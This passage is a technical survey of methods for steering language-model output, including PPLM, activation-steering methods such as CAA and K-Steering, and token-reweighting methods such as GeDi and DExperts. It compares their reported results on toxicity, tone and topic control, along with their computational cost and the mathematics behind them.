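Differences in sampling probably inflate the first result. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt from plain GPT-2 but only ten from PPLM, to save time, and the worst of ten is usually milder than the worst of 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, plain GPT-2's 48 percent would fall to about 23 percent with ten draws. It would fall less if a minority of prompts caused most of the toxicity. PPLM also sampled from only the ten most probable tokens, while plain GPT-2 sampled from the smallest set of tokens that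 together hold 90 percent of the probability (nucleus sampling), which can include many more rare words. The unsteered model was also the smaller GPT-2, but this probably matters little because the two sizes showed similar toxicity in a separate check.

Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling and 25 continuations for both PPLM and the baseline, and PPLM's advantage almost disappeared. But Welbl and colleagues found a clear reduction in toxicity with nucleus sampling too, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. Their model had learned from different, less toxic text, and each group trained its own toxicity classifier on its own model's activations.

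Liu and colleagues also used a larger step size, 0.20, which was ten times the value in the original detoxification test. They chose it after trying several on 20 prompts. The steering raised average perplexity from 25.5 to 32.6, so it was changing the text, but it didn't make the text less toxic. Overly large steps or a poorly fitting classifier could each produce this pattern, and the published results don't distinguish between the two.

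The choice of measure explains another part of the gap with the original paper, which counted toxic passages individually. If a fifth of a prompt's continuations are toxic, the chance that a set of 25 includes at least one toxic continuation is 99.6 percent. Halving the toxic share lowers that chance only to 93 percent, so a real improvement can almost disappear in this measure. Large improvements still show up, as when DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52 to about 12 percent.

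Welbl and colleagues also compared PPLM with a version of drafting and discarding that generates up to four plain drafts and returns the first one that a separate classifier passes as safe, or the safest if none passes. With this method, 5 percent of non-toxic prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 25 percent for PPLM. Using both methods lowered the figure to 3 percent. The separate classifier was a fine-tuned BERT, much larger than PPLM's single-layer classifier, so its greater accuracy may account for some of the difference.

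Perspective's scores also have limits. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge toxicity, and that cutting a continuation off in the middle of a word can create an apparent insult. Human raters confirmed that detoxification reduced toxicity overall, but after strong detoxification they found most of the texts with high Perspective scores harmless. Many of these harmless texts mentioned identity terms such as "gay".

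### Tone on larger models

Results from sentiment tests on larger versions of GPT-2 also conflict. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) compared PPLM with its own method, which reweights tokens using a smaller language model trained on labelled text. Both methods steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL as it continued the openings of 50 book chapters. Annotators rated how positive each continuation was, from 1 to 5, and how much it read like a book.

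| Method | Positivity when steered up | Positivity when steered down | Book-like (up / down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 3.53 | 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 |
| GeDi | 3.65 | 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 |

Plain GPT2-XL scored 3.18 for positivity and 4.18 for resemblance to a book. Compared with this baseline, PPLM moved the tone in both directions with little loss of book-like style. GeDi was only slightly better than PPLM at positive steering but clearly better at negative steering.

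PPLM did much worse in the test by Liu and colleagues. They selected neutral prompts, for which GPT-2 Large produced 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25, and measured the positive share with an automatic classifier. PPLM raised that share from 50.0 to 52.7 percent when steering towards positivity and lowered it to 39.1 percent when steering towards negativity. DExperts raised it to 94.5 percent and lowered it to 3.8 percent. PPLM's perplexity averaged 142 in the positive direction and 182 in the negative one, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2.

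Liu and colleagues attribute those high averages to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity, so typical PPLM text wasn't necessarily unreadable. If 99 of 100 continuations had a perplexity of 30, a single one at about 11,200 would raise the average to 142.

The step size may well have caused these breakdowns. Because PPLM runs so slowly, Liu and colleagues did not retune it for sentiment. They reused the step size of 0.20 from their toxicity test, whereas the original sentiment experiments used 0.03, though on a smaller model. Krause and colleagues applied a repetition penalty to every method. This penalty lowers the logits of words already in the text, so it would have suppressed some of the failures that large steps cause.

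Comparing 52.7 percent with the original paper's 73.7 percent is also misleading, because the higher figure comes from human judgements of the best of ten drafts. Dathathri and colleagues also scored their passages with an automatic classifier, and by that measure updates alone raised accuracy from 52.2 to 64.4 percent. In Liu and colleagues' test, the matching figure, averaged over the two directions, rose from 50.0 to 56.8 percent. PPLM's effect was thus about half as large in the later test, a much smaller discrepancy than the one between the headline numbers.

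### Running the code again

ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* reran the released program on one of the original examples, steering "The potato" towards military topics. With the settings unchanged, only one of three passages contained a military word, and that passage was closer to cooking. After tuning, all three contained military words but had no real connection to potatoes. Tuning is difficult because, in a sweep across 400 combinations of settings, those that gave more fluent text also tended to make it more repetitive.

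In a few hand-picked samples, the prompt often had more influence than the word list. A list of 50 machine-learning terms, with no prompt, produced vaguely technical text that was not about machine learning. The prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset." produced text about machine learning without any list. A list of question words produced no questions, but starting with "What" and steering towards a question mark produced several.

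In the most informative experiment, PPLM steered text towards common English words to make it easier to read. Using a list of the thousand most common words raised their share of the text from 61 to 79 percent. Readability barely changed, with two standard formulas showing slightly easier text and two showing slightly harder text. PPLM had improved on what its score measured, but readability also depends on the length and structure of sentences, which a word list doesn't capture.

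None of these tests isolates the effect of scoring only as far as the next token, so they can't show whether the short horizon explains that result or PPLM's poor showing against DExperts. Gehman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both set the horizon length to 1 and tried no other value. The comparisons with GeDi and DExperts also change the guide, its training data and the point of intervention at once. A test of the horizon would need to vary only the length of the scored continuation, keeping the model, classifier and steering strength the same. It would also help to test an attribute that a reader can't judge until the end of the text, since topic, tone and toxicity often show within a few words.

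The tests date from 2019 to 2022 and used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They are weak evidence of how PPLM would perform on current models, which follow written instructions far better than GPT-2 does.

### The cost in time

Krause and colleagues found that PPLM, with ten updates per token, took 3.116 seconds to generate each token on GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL alone took 0.060 seconds per token, and GeDi took 0.095. At those speeds, a 256-token passage takes about 13 minutes with PPLM and 15 seconds without it. Liu and colleagues found that PPLM on GPT-2 Large took 25.39 seconds to generate a continuation of up to 20 tokens. Plain GPT-2 took 0.094 seconds, and DExperts took 0.19 to 0.33, depending on the size of its helper models.

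PPLM was about 52 times slower than the plain model in one test and 270 times slower in the other. Some of this difference probably comes from how each group ran the plain model, since processing many prompts together lowers the average time per prompt. But any version of PPLM will be slow. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so ten updates take at least as long as thirty ordinary predictions, not counting the extra passes for the classifier's stand-in token.

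Because PPLM takes so much compute, researchers also tested it on fewer prompts than other methods. Gehman et al. and Welbl et al. used 10,000 prompts for PPLM and 100,000 for other methods, while Liu et al. used 1,000 and 10,000.

It also affects how to read the original ablation, which gave ranking and PPLM the same number of drafts but not the same computing time. At the speeds for GPT2-XL, the plain model can write about 52 passages in the time PPLM takes to write one. If 3.7 percent of plain passages are positive, as in the original test, about two of the 52 would be, and a good classifier could pick one out. Topic steering makes only three updates per token, so the plain model could write roughly 16 passages in the same time, nearly two of them on topic at the average rate of 11.1 percent. PPLM compares better when the attribute is rarer. Only 4.4 percent of plain passages were on military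 topics, so 16 drafts would contain fewer than one on average, while PPLM's updates raised the rate for a single draft to 18.9 percent.

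## Gradient steering of activations in newer models

Newer methods avoid PPLM's slow backward passes through the language model by attaching the classifier directly to the activations they change. They usually work on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The simplest kind of activation steering adds a fixed vector at a chosen layer:

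h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one token's position, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a standard method, builds v from pairs of texts, one with the attribute and one without. It subtracts the second text's activation from the first's and averages the differences over many pairs. CAA doesn't compute a gradient, but its vector is closely related to one.

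### When the gradient is the same everywhere

A linear classifier gives an activation h the logit w·h + b, whose gradient with respect to h is w at every activation. A gradient step of size α therefore always adds αw, so a program can store w once and never compute a gradient during generation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gets its steering vector by rescaling the weights of a classifier that separates responses written under aligned instructions from responses written under malicious ones.

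CAA's vector can also be read as a gradient. Suppose the activations with and without the attribute follow normal distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same variance σ² in every direction. The log-odds that an activation h has the attribute are then linear in h, and their gradient is (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ². This gradient points in the same direction as the vector that CAA adds.

A method can also follow the gradient of the log-probability instead of the logit. For a linear classifier with two classes, that gradient is (1 − p)w, where p is the probability that the attribute is already present, so the direction stays fixed but the push weakens as p rises. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also combines a fixed direction with a varying strength, but there the strength is a separate, learned linear function of the current activation.

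PPLM's sentiment classifier is also linear, but PPLM's steering direction changes from token to token because the gradient passes through the model's non-linear layers before reaching the cache.

With a non-linear classifier, the steering direction depends on the current activation even when nothing lies between the activation and the classifier. Suppose one entry of the activation is −2 for dry humour, +2 for exuberant humour and 0 for neutral text. If both kinds of humour are equally common, the humorous examples average 0, like the neutral ones, so CAA's vector is 0 in that entry. A non-linear classifier can learn that both extremes are humorous, and its gradient then pushes a value of 0.5 up and a value of −0.5 down.

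*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) derives the same distinction for image generators by moving each activation along a learned path. Raising z by α always adds αw on a straight path, c + zw, but on a curved path the added vector depends on where the activation starts.

### K-Steering step by step

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced K-Steering, which uses one non-linear classifier to steer towards several attributes at once. It works as follows:

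1. The developers collect responses with known attributes and record the activation at the final position of each, at one layer of the model.
2. They train a classifier on these activations. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and one output per attribute. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative.
3. During generation, the classifier computes logits for the current activation a, and K-Steering combines them into a loss: L = −(mean logit of the wanted attributes) + (mean logit of the unwanted attributes).
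4. K-Steering moves the activation against the gradient of this loss, a ← a − α∇L, and can repeat the move. A decay rate r shrinks the step size each time, from α to αr, αr² and so on.
5. The language model's remaining layers continue from the changed activation.

A hidden unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to the gradient, so the direction changes only when a unit switches on or off. Unless that happens, repeating the step is the same as taking one longer step. With a linear classifier, ten steps with a decay rate of 0.9 would equal a single step about 6.5 times as long as the first.

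The loss uses logits, which can all rise together, whereas PPLM's word lists had to split the next token's probability between topics. However, the classifier is trained with a softmax, which treats the attributes as mutually exclusive, so it is never trained on a response labelled both cautious and empathetic.

The gradient passes only through the small classifier. For Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models tested, the classifier has about 850,000 weights, less than 0.03 percent as many as the language model. Oozeer and colleagues say K-Steering takes several orders of magnitude more computation than CAA, but CAA only adds a vector. If K-Steering takes a few gradient steps per token, both methods add little computation compared with running the model.

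To remove an attribute, K-Steering has a variant that needs only one gradient. Let v be the gradient of the unwanted attributes' mean logit. The variant computes

a′ = a − 2 × (a·v / v·v) × v

Subtracting the projection once would delete the part of the activation that lies along v. Subtracting it twice reverses that part, so the activation is reflected and keeps its length. If a is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), deletion gives (0, 4) and reflection gives (−3, 4). However, the formula reverses the part along v whether it is positive or negative. An activation of (−3, 4), which already points away from the unwanted attribute, therefore becomes (3, 4), which points toward it.

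In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, reflection did better than deleting a fixed direction for six of ten debating styles. For six conversational tones, it tied once and lost five times. Four of the losses were small, but for the expert tone reflection scored 0.43 against deletion's 0.70.

### The developers' tests

Oozeer and colleagues built two datasets. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in an expert, empathetic, cautious, casual or concise tone. DebateMix has 978 debate questions and ten styles of argument, such as citing data or appealing to precedent. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, but did not test Mistral on DebateMix.

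The main test compared one step of K-Steering at one layer with CAA and with Deep Causal Transcoding (DCT), which finds steering vectors without labelled examples. For each method and combination of attributes, the test used the largest strength found at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent. A second classifier, applied to the steered model's final layer, then measured the rise in the target attributes' probability. Each cell gives this rise for CAA, DCT and K-Steering, in that order.

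| Test | One attribute | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, tones | 0.11 / 0.18 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.09 |
| Llama, tones | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.07 |
| Mistral, tones | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| OLMo, debate | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.09 |
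| Llama, debate | 0.02 / 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.09 |

In the paper's table, K-Steering came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, tied with DCT on Mistral with three tones, and came behind CAA on Mistral with two tones. The paper's text mentions the tie but says K-Steering won every other comparison. K-Steering's debate scores are also identical for the two models in every column, which may be a copying error.

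Scores fall as the number of attributes grows, partly because the classifier's probabilities add up to one. Three target attributes can therefore average at most one third.

A more serious problem is that the scoring classifier has the same design and training procedure as the steering classifier. A gradient step can raise the score of one classifier, and of others like it, without changing the text much. Oozeer and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rate the text itself. For each of the 15 settings, they used the combination of attributes for which the classifier's scores for K-Steering and CAA differed most. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the classifier about the winner in 10 of the 15 cases. Random choices would agree at least that often about 15 percent of the time. In all five disagreements GPT-4o-mini rated CAA higher, and three of them involved three attributes, although K-Steering was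 designed for combining attributes.

When both methods steered at every layer, K-Steering and CAA each won two of six comparisons and tied in the other two. In one series on Llama, which steered towards citing data and away from straw-man arguments, scores kept improving over ten steps with step sizes up to 1. With sizes between 1 and 3, scores peaked within a few steps, and larger sizes soon produced incoherent text that scored zero. The best step size varied by layer, from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27.

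### Comparisons from 2026

Later comparisons by other groups mostly favour fixed vectors. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, ran K-Steering and CAA on ToneBank with three models, including the same Llama-3.2-3B. They tested every combination of one, two or three tones and had GPT-4o-mini rate each target tone from 0 to 10. Averaged over the three models, the ratings were:

| Tones steered at once | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering |
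|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.92 | 6.14 | 4.28 |
| Two | 5.04 | 5.80 | 4.95 |
| Three | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.03 |

K-Steering did worse than CAA in all nine combinations of model and number of tones, and in six of them it did no better than the unsteered model. On the two Llama models, its text was also less coherent than the unsteered text. On Qwen-2.5-7B, its ratings and coherence barely changed, so the calibrated steering had hardly any effect there. In one of the original experiments, a small test of general knowledge, K-Steering kept Llama's accuracy at exactly 57.3 percent for five of six tone combinations, while CAA lowered it. Either harmless steering or very weak steering could explain that result.

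*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on harmful requests. CAA raised the share that Llama-3.1-8B handled safely from 72.4 to 87.1 percent, and K-Steering raised it to 77.7 percent. On Qwen3-8B, CAA raised the share from 86.4 to 87.0 percent, while K-Steering lowered it to 85.5 percent. Gemma-2-9B was already above 94 percent and barely changed. Some of CAA's lead on Llama may come from refusing more often in general, because its score on a test of harmless questions that look dangerous fell from 94.5 to 85.0 percent, while K-Steering's fell to 87.0 percent.

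Other gradient methods have had mixed results. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (*First-Order Steering*, 2026) steered three models towards heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language, alone and in combination. RE-Control, which takes 30 gradient steps on a small non-linear classifier, produced the requested style 12.9 percent of the time. ODESteer, which takes ten steps along a different non-linear score, reached 23.2 percent, and CAA reached 27.4 percent. The ranking depends on the model, since ODESteer beat CAA on Mistral-7B by 39.2 to 31.6 percent.

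The results may be weak because many changes to an activation can raise a non-linear classifier's score, but only some of them match changes that occur when the language model writes in the requested style. CAA's vector averages differences between activations the model actually produced, which ties it more closely to the model's behaviour. The comparisons don't test this explanation directly.

Oozeer and colleagues also leave plain prompting out of their main results, which is a serious gap for attributes such as tone. They got their examples of each tone by instructing the model to respond in that tone, so the steering is meant to reproduce something the model already does when prompted. A fair test would compare steering with prompting.

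Fixed vectors are also easier to use with large models. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, added them to models of up to 70 billion parameters split across several processors, with no extra passes through the model.

### Using gradients in advance

Some methods use gradients only to build a fixed vector before generation begins. GrAInS, from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, starts with prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. It uses gradients to find which prompt tokens most affect the difference

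log p(preferred response | prompt) − log p(rejected response | prompt)

When a model is already confident, the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important token. GrAInS therefore uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. It masks the three tokens that most favour the preferred response and records how the model's activations change, then does the same for the three that most favour the rejected response. It extracts one main direction for each group from these changes over 50 examples, and subtracts the rejected direction from the preferred one. This gives one vector per layer, which GrAInS adds to the activation at every position before rescaling the activation to its original length.

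GrAInS improved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 13.2 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by 0.12 percent, while CAA lowered it by 17.8 percent.

Kunda and colleagues also compute derivatives in advance. They fine-tune a small set of added weights for each style, measure how a layer's activations change as those weights are gradually switched on, and average the result over many prompts. Steering with the resulting fixed vectors reached 46.4 percent in their test, well above CAA. Adding the fine-tuned weights in every layer did much better, at 79.9 percent.

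### How far ahead the classifier looks

K-Steering trains its classifier on activations from the final position of a response, which can reflect everything written before it. During steering, it applies the classifier at every position, so in the middle of a response the gradient moves the activation towards those found at the end of, say, an empathetic response. K-Steering doesn't generate possible continuations or estimate how they would score. Its training also does little to teach the classifier to detect signs of what the model will write next, since a finished response has no continuation.

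Oozeer and colleagues say that their loss takes the whole sequence into account because it averages the logits over all positions. But the classifier handles each position separately. For a text of n tokens, the gradient at position i is

∂L/∂aᵢ = (1/n) × ∇ℓ(aᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss for a single position. The averaging only divides the step by n. Information about earlier text enters through the activation itself, and later text doesn't enter at all.

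This is a minor limitation for many tones. An empathetic response is usually empathetic in most of its sentences, so pushing every position the same way tends to make the whole response empathetic. Some evidence suggests that a classifier for whole responses can also work on single tokens. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a linear classifier trained on activations averaged over each response also separated the activations of individual tokens. This supports K-Steering's approach only indirectly, because the result concerns aligned and malicious behaviour and the classifier was trained on averages instead of final positions.

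Conciseness is harder because it depends partly on when the response stops, and a response made of terse sentences can still be too long. Some of DebateMix's styles also require different things at different points, such as "concession and pivot", which means granting a minor point and then turning to a stronger argument. Steering constantly towards that style doesn't specify when to do each, although the model may get the order right by itself once it has started. CAA has the same limitation because it adds the same vector throughout. The main results average over all the styles, so they don't show whether either method does worse on "concession and pivot".

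## Steering by reweighting next-token probabilities

Token reweighting acts on the model's output instead of its activations. A guide gives every candidate token w a score g(w), and the method samples from

new probability of w ∝ p(w) × g(w)^ω

Here p(w) is the model's own probability and ω sets the strength. At ω = 0 the guide has no effect. At ω = 1, if g(w) is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute once w is chosen, the rule is Bayes' rule applied to a single token. Suppose the model considers three words after "The soup was", and the guide scores them for positive tone:

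| | cold | warm | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Guide score | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Result at ω = 1 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.211 |
| Result at ω = 2 | 0.109 | 0.543 | 0.348 |

The rule adds ω log g(w) to each token's logit. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves that a suitable set of scores can turn the model's distribution into any other distribution over the tokens to which the model gives nonzero probability. Each token's score must be its desired probability divided by its original one. How far ahead the method looks therefore depends on what the guide's scores measure, not on reweighting itself.

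### A fixed bonus for listed words

The simplest guide is a list of words. Plain weighted decoding adds the same bonus to the logit of every listed word, which multiplies those words' probabilities by a constant before rescaling. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a version that used a constant of 11. With that constant, listed words that start with a total probability of S end with 11S / (1 + 10S), so 1 percent becomes 10 percent and 5 percent becomes 37 percent.

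The bonus stays the same however often the listed words have appeared, so it amplifies the language model's tendency to repeat words. If the first appearance of "planet" raises the word's probability from 1 to 5 percent in the model's own prediction, its probability after the bonus rises from 10 to 37 percent, and another appearance can raise it again. Every unlisted word loses probability, including relevant ones such as "telescope", until the listed words in the text lead the model to predict more words on the topic.

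In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) found both effects when they steered GPT-2 medium towards seven topics. Weighted decoding often degenerated into repeating the list, and the ratio of distinct words to all words fell from 0.35 to 0.16. The steered passages also contained fewer related words from outside the list, 0.14 per passage compared with 0.22 without steering. Annotators rated their fluency at 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for plain GPT-2. The damage was milder in Dathathri and colleagues' version, where the ratio of distinct words fell from 0.37 to 0.29.

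The bonus can also depend on a measurable feature of each word. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) used this approach on a chatbot. To keep replies relevant, they favoured words similar in meaning to the other speaker's last message. Asked about going out for coffee, the bot mentioned Starbucks at a moderate weight, but at a high weight it listed "espresso, latte, tea, etc." To get more questions, they favoured question words, which sometimes produced "What???????" A negative weight on question words discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", because "how" is a question word.

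Whether a sentence is a question depends on the whole sentence, so a bonus for single words represents this property badly. Weighted decoding worked much better against repetition, because the prefix and the candidate word are enough to determine whether a word pair would repeat. Penalising repeated pairs improved every aspect of conversation that See and colleagues measured. But the penalty also discouraged pairs such as "do you" and "what is", so a model trained to ask a question in every reply did so only 80 percent of the time.

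### GeDi and Bayes' rule over the whole vocabulary

A classifier can replace the word list, but an ordinary classifier has to run on the text once for each candidate token. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, choosing one token takes 20,000 passes. GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", avoids this by using a small language model as the classifier.

The guide is a class-conditional language model, like CTRL. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on labelled texts, each beginning with a code for its label. During generation the guide reads the prefix x twice, once with the code for the wanted label c and once with the code for the unwanted label c̄. Bayes' rule then gives the score of a candidate w:

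g(w) = P(c) P(x, w | c) / [P(c) P(x, w | c) + P(c̄) P(x, w | c̄)]

Each P(x, w | ·) is a product of next-token probabilities. The guide has already computed the factors for the prefix, so it needs only one new factor for each code, and a single pass computes that factor for the whole vocabulary. The guide therefore needs two passes, one for each code, instead of 20,000. A classifier such as BERT, which reads in both directions, would also have to process the earlier tokens again for every candidate.

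Suppose the prefix "The soup was" favours neither label, and the guide makes these predictions:

| | cold | warm | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the positive code | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| With the negative code | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| GeDi score | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The score for "superb" is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 0.80. The scores are the same as in the first table, so at ω = 1 the chance of "superb" again rises from 0.10 to 0.211.

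Comparing two codes also cancels what they share. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under either code, so the word scores near one half and is not boosted. Krause and colleagues used such a guide on its own to continue book openings in a positive tone, and annotators said that 61 percent of the continuations resembled film reviews. The figure was 2 percent when the same guide steered GPT2-XL.

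To steer GeDi strongly, Krause and colleagues set ω to 30 in most experiments and add a filter. The filter ranks the candidates by guide score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their combined reweighted probability is at least 20 percent. It also keeps any other candidate with a guide score above 0.8 and removes the rest. In the example at ω = 1, "superb" ranks first and has 21.1 percent of the reweighted probability, while "warm" and "cold" do not score above 0.8. The filter removes both, which raises the probability of "superb" from its original 0.10 to 1.

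For topics, the guide learns to judge whether a topic word matches the text that follows it. Krause and colleagues trained it on four kinds of news. Annotators' relevance ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.95 to 4.41 for business and from 1.97 to 3.45 for science and technology. A user can also insert a topic word absent from training, such as "space" or "history". This worked well after short, neutral prompts but less well after longer ones.

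### DExperts and the ratio of two models

DExperts uses two separately fine-tuned language models. The expert learns from text with the wanted attribute, and the anti-expert learns from text with the opposite one. Liu and colleagues combine their logits, z⁺ and z⁻, with the frozen model's logits z:

new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. If the two rows of predictions in the GeDi example come from an expert and an anti-expert, the ratios are 0.25 for "cold", 1 for "warm" and 4 for "superb".

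| | cold | warm | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Result at α = 1 | 0.135 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Result at α = 2 | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.788 |

The same predictions steer more strongly here than under GeDi's rule, which raised "superb" only to 0.348 at ω = 2. A GeDi score can't exceed 1, whereas a ratio has no upper limit.

That freedom can give rare tokens too much weight. Suppose a token that makes no sense in context has a probability of 0.00001 under the frozen model, 0.0003 under the expert and 0.000001 under the anti-expert. Its ratio is 300, and at α = 2 its weight becomes 0.9, more than twice the weight of "warm". Liu and colleagues therefore remove unlikely tokens before combining the logits. In their main tests, they choose which tokens to keep by applying nucleus sampling's 90 percent cutoff to the frozen model's probabilities.

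This protects fluency but limits which tokens steering can select. In the example, "cold" and "warm" together have exactly 90 percent of the probability, so the rule would exclude "superb" before the expert could raise its probability. DExperts would then choose "warm" 93 percent of the time at α = 2.

Liu and colleagues also tried using only an anti-expert, with the frozen model serving as the expert. At α = 2 the rule becomes p³/(P⁻)², which sharpens the model's distribution as well as steering it. The text became less varied, and steering with only an anti-expert for negative tone made 61 percent of continuations from neutral prompts positive, compared with 94 percent for an expert and an anti-expert together. They attribute the weaker detoxification results to a poorer contrast. The frozen model and the anti-expert differ in subject matter as well as in the attribute, so less cancels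 out in the ratio of their probabilities.

### Why an ideal guide is a forecast

Yang and Klein train a classifier to predict the attribute of the finished text. They say earlier weighted decoding instead models the attribute of the text so far. That description is accurate for word lists and for classifiers that learn only from complete texts but must score fragments. It does not hold in principle for GeDi or DExperts.

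A class-conditional language model learns from every prefix of every labelled document. If it learns perfectly, P(x | c) is the probability that a document with label c begins with x, whatever comes afterwards. Let y stand for a complete continuation. Then

P(c | x) = P(c) P(x | c) / P(x) = Σ_y P(c, x, y) / P(x)

= Σ_y P(y | x) P(c | x, y)

The last line averages the probability that the finished document has the label over all possible endings, weighting each ending by how likely it is. This average is a value function, meaning the expected attribute score of the finished text given the prefix and a rule for continuing it. Here, the rule is to continue as the labelled documents do.

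Counting gives the same result. If 12 of 100 positive restaurant reviews and 4 of 100 negative ones begin "Although the soup was cold", a perfect guide assigns this opening a probability of 0.12 under a positive tone and 0.04 under a negative one. Its score for a positive tone is therefore 0.12 / 0.16, or 0.75. This score, which the guide computes without generating any continuations, matches the share of reviews with this opening that are positive (12 of 16), even though the opening itself contains only a complaint.

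An expert's ratio has a similar meaning. A perfect expert gives the next token's probability in documents with the label, and Bayes' rule expands it as

P⁺(w | x) = P(w | x) × P(c | x, w) / P(c | x)

The anti-expert's formula has c̄ in place of c. Dividing one by the other removes P(w | x):

P⁺(w | x) / P⁻(w | x) = [P(c | x, w) / P(c̄ | x, w)] ÷ [P(c | x) / P(c̄ | x)]

The ratio is the factor by which choosing w changes the odds that the finished document will have the label. The second bracket is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) derives a similar ratio, the label's probability after the token divided by its probability before it. It uses the change in probability as a reward for training a model one token at a time.

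If the guide's training documents were distributed exactly like the frozen model's own text, GeDi's basic rule at ω = 1 would sample from p(x|a), the target distribution. DExperts at α = 1 multiplies by the forecast odds of the attribute instead of its probability, so it steers too strongly. The difference is small for rare attributes, whose odds and probability are nearly equal, but large for attributes that are already likely. If one token makes a positive ending 90 percent likely and another makes it 99 percent likely, exact steering favours the second by a factor of 1.1 and DExperts by a factor of 11.

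### What spoils the forecast

GeDi's largest departure from the exact formula is length normalisation. Krause and colleagues raise each P(x, w | ·) to the power s/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and s is a scale learned in training. They found that this made generation more robust for texts of varying length. It also averages the evidence over tokens instead of accumulating it. If an opening makes a positive ending nine times as likely as a negative one and the following words are neutral, the predicted probability of a positive ending should stay at 0.90. With s = 1, GeDi's score would fall to 0.53 after 20 tokens and keep moving towards 0.5.

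GeDi's effect on each new token also weakens as the text gets longer. Suppose the prefix favours neither code, and the next token is four times as likely under the positive code as under the negative one. With s = 1 and ω = 30, GeDi multiplies that token's weight, relative to a neutral token, by about 116 if it is the 4th token of the text, 2.8 if it is the 20th and 1.2 if it is the 100th. A larger s increases all three factors, but no single value of s gives the correct factor at every length.

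High exponents also distort the forecast by penalising uncertainty. Suppose one token leads to a text scoring 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always leads to a text scoring 0.6. To steer more strongly, a user can square the scores of the finished texts. The averages are then 0.5 and 0.36, which favours the first token. Squaring the forecasts instead gives 0.25 and 0.36, which favours the second. At GeDi's exponent of 30, the second token gets 237 times the weight of the first, even though the first would still have the higher average if the exponent were applied to the finished texts.

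This probably helps explain why the model that Krause and colleagues steered away from toxic language sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. They explain that the guide can't confidently classify a text as harmless until the text is over, so it rates ending early as safe. Even a perfect forecast would slightly favour stopping, because a finished text can't become toxic. If 5 percent of continuations would turn toxic, a perfect forecast would give stopping a weight of 1 and continuing a weight of 0.95. But raising the weights to the power of 30 reduces 0.95 to 0.21, so stopping gets nearly five times the weight of continuing.

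Krause and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the guide a prior probability of about 0.88 that the text is harmless. In this example, that would reduce the preference for stopping from a factor of 4.7 to about 1.2. They also had to raise the filter's exemption threshold from 0.8 to 0.97, because the higher scores would otherwise have exempted too many tokens.

Training also makes the guide depart from the ideal. Most GeDi guides are trained both to predict the next token and to classify complete documents, and the second objective does not directly train them on unfinished ones. It can still improve steering. In topic control, an automatic classifier assigned the generated text to the right topic 74 percent of the time when the guide was trained with both objectives, compared with 61 percent when it was trained only to predict tokens.

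Prediction errors affect both methods, and they do the most harm to distant forecasts. An early token may raise the chance of the right ending only from 50 to 52 percent, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.08 between the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities for that token. If the expert overestimates the token's probability by 10 percent and the anti-expert underestimates it by 10 percent, their errors alone produce a ratio of 1.22. A word such as "superb" has a ratio large enough to outweigh errors of this size. So in practice these guides may respond mostly to words that reveal the attribute immediately, even though their formulas don't require it.

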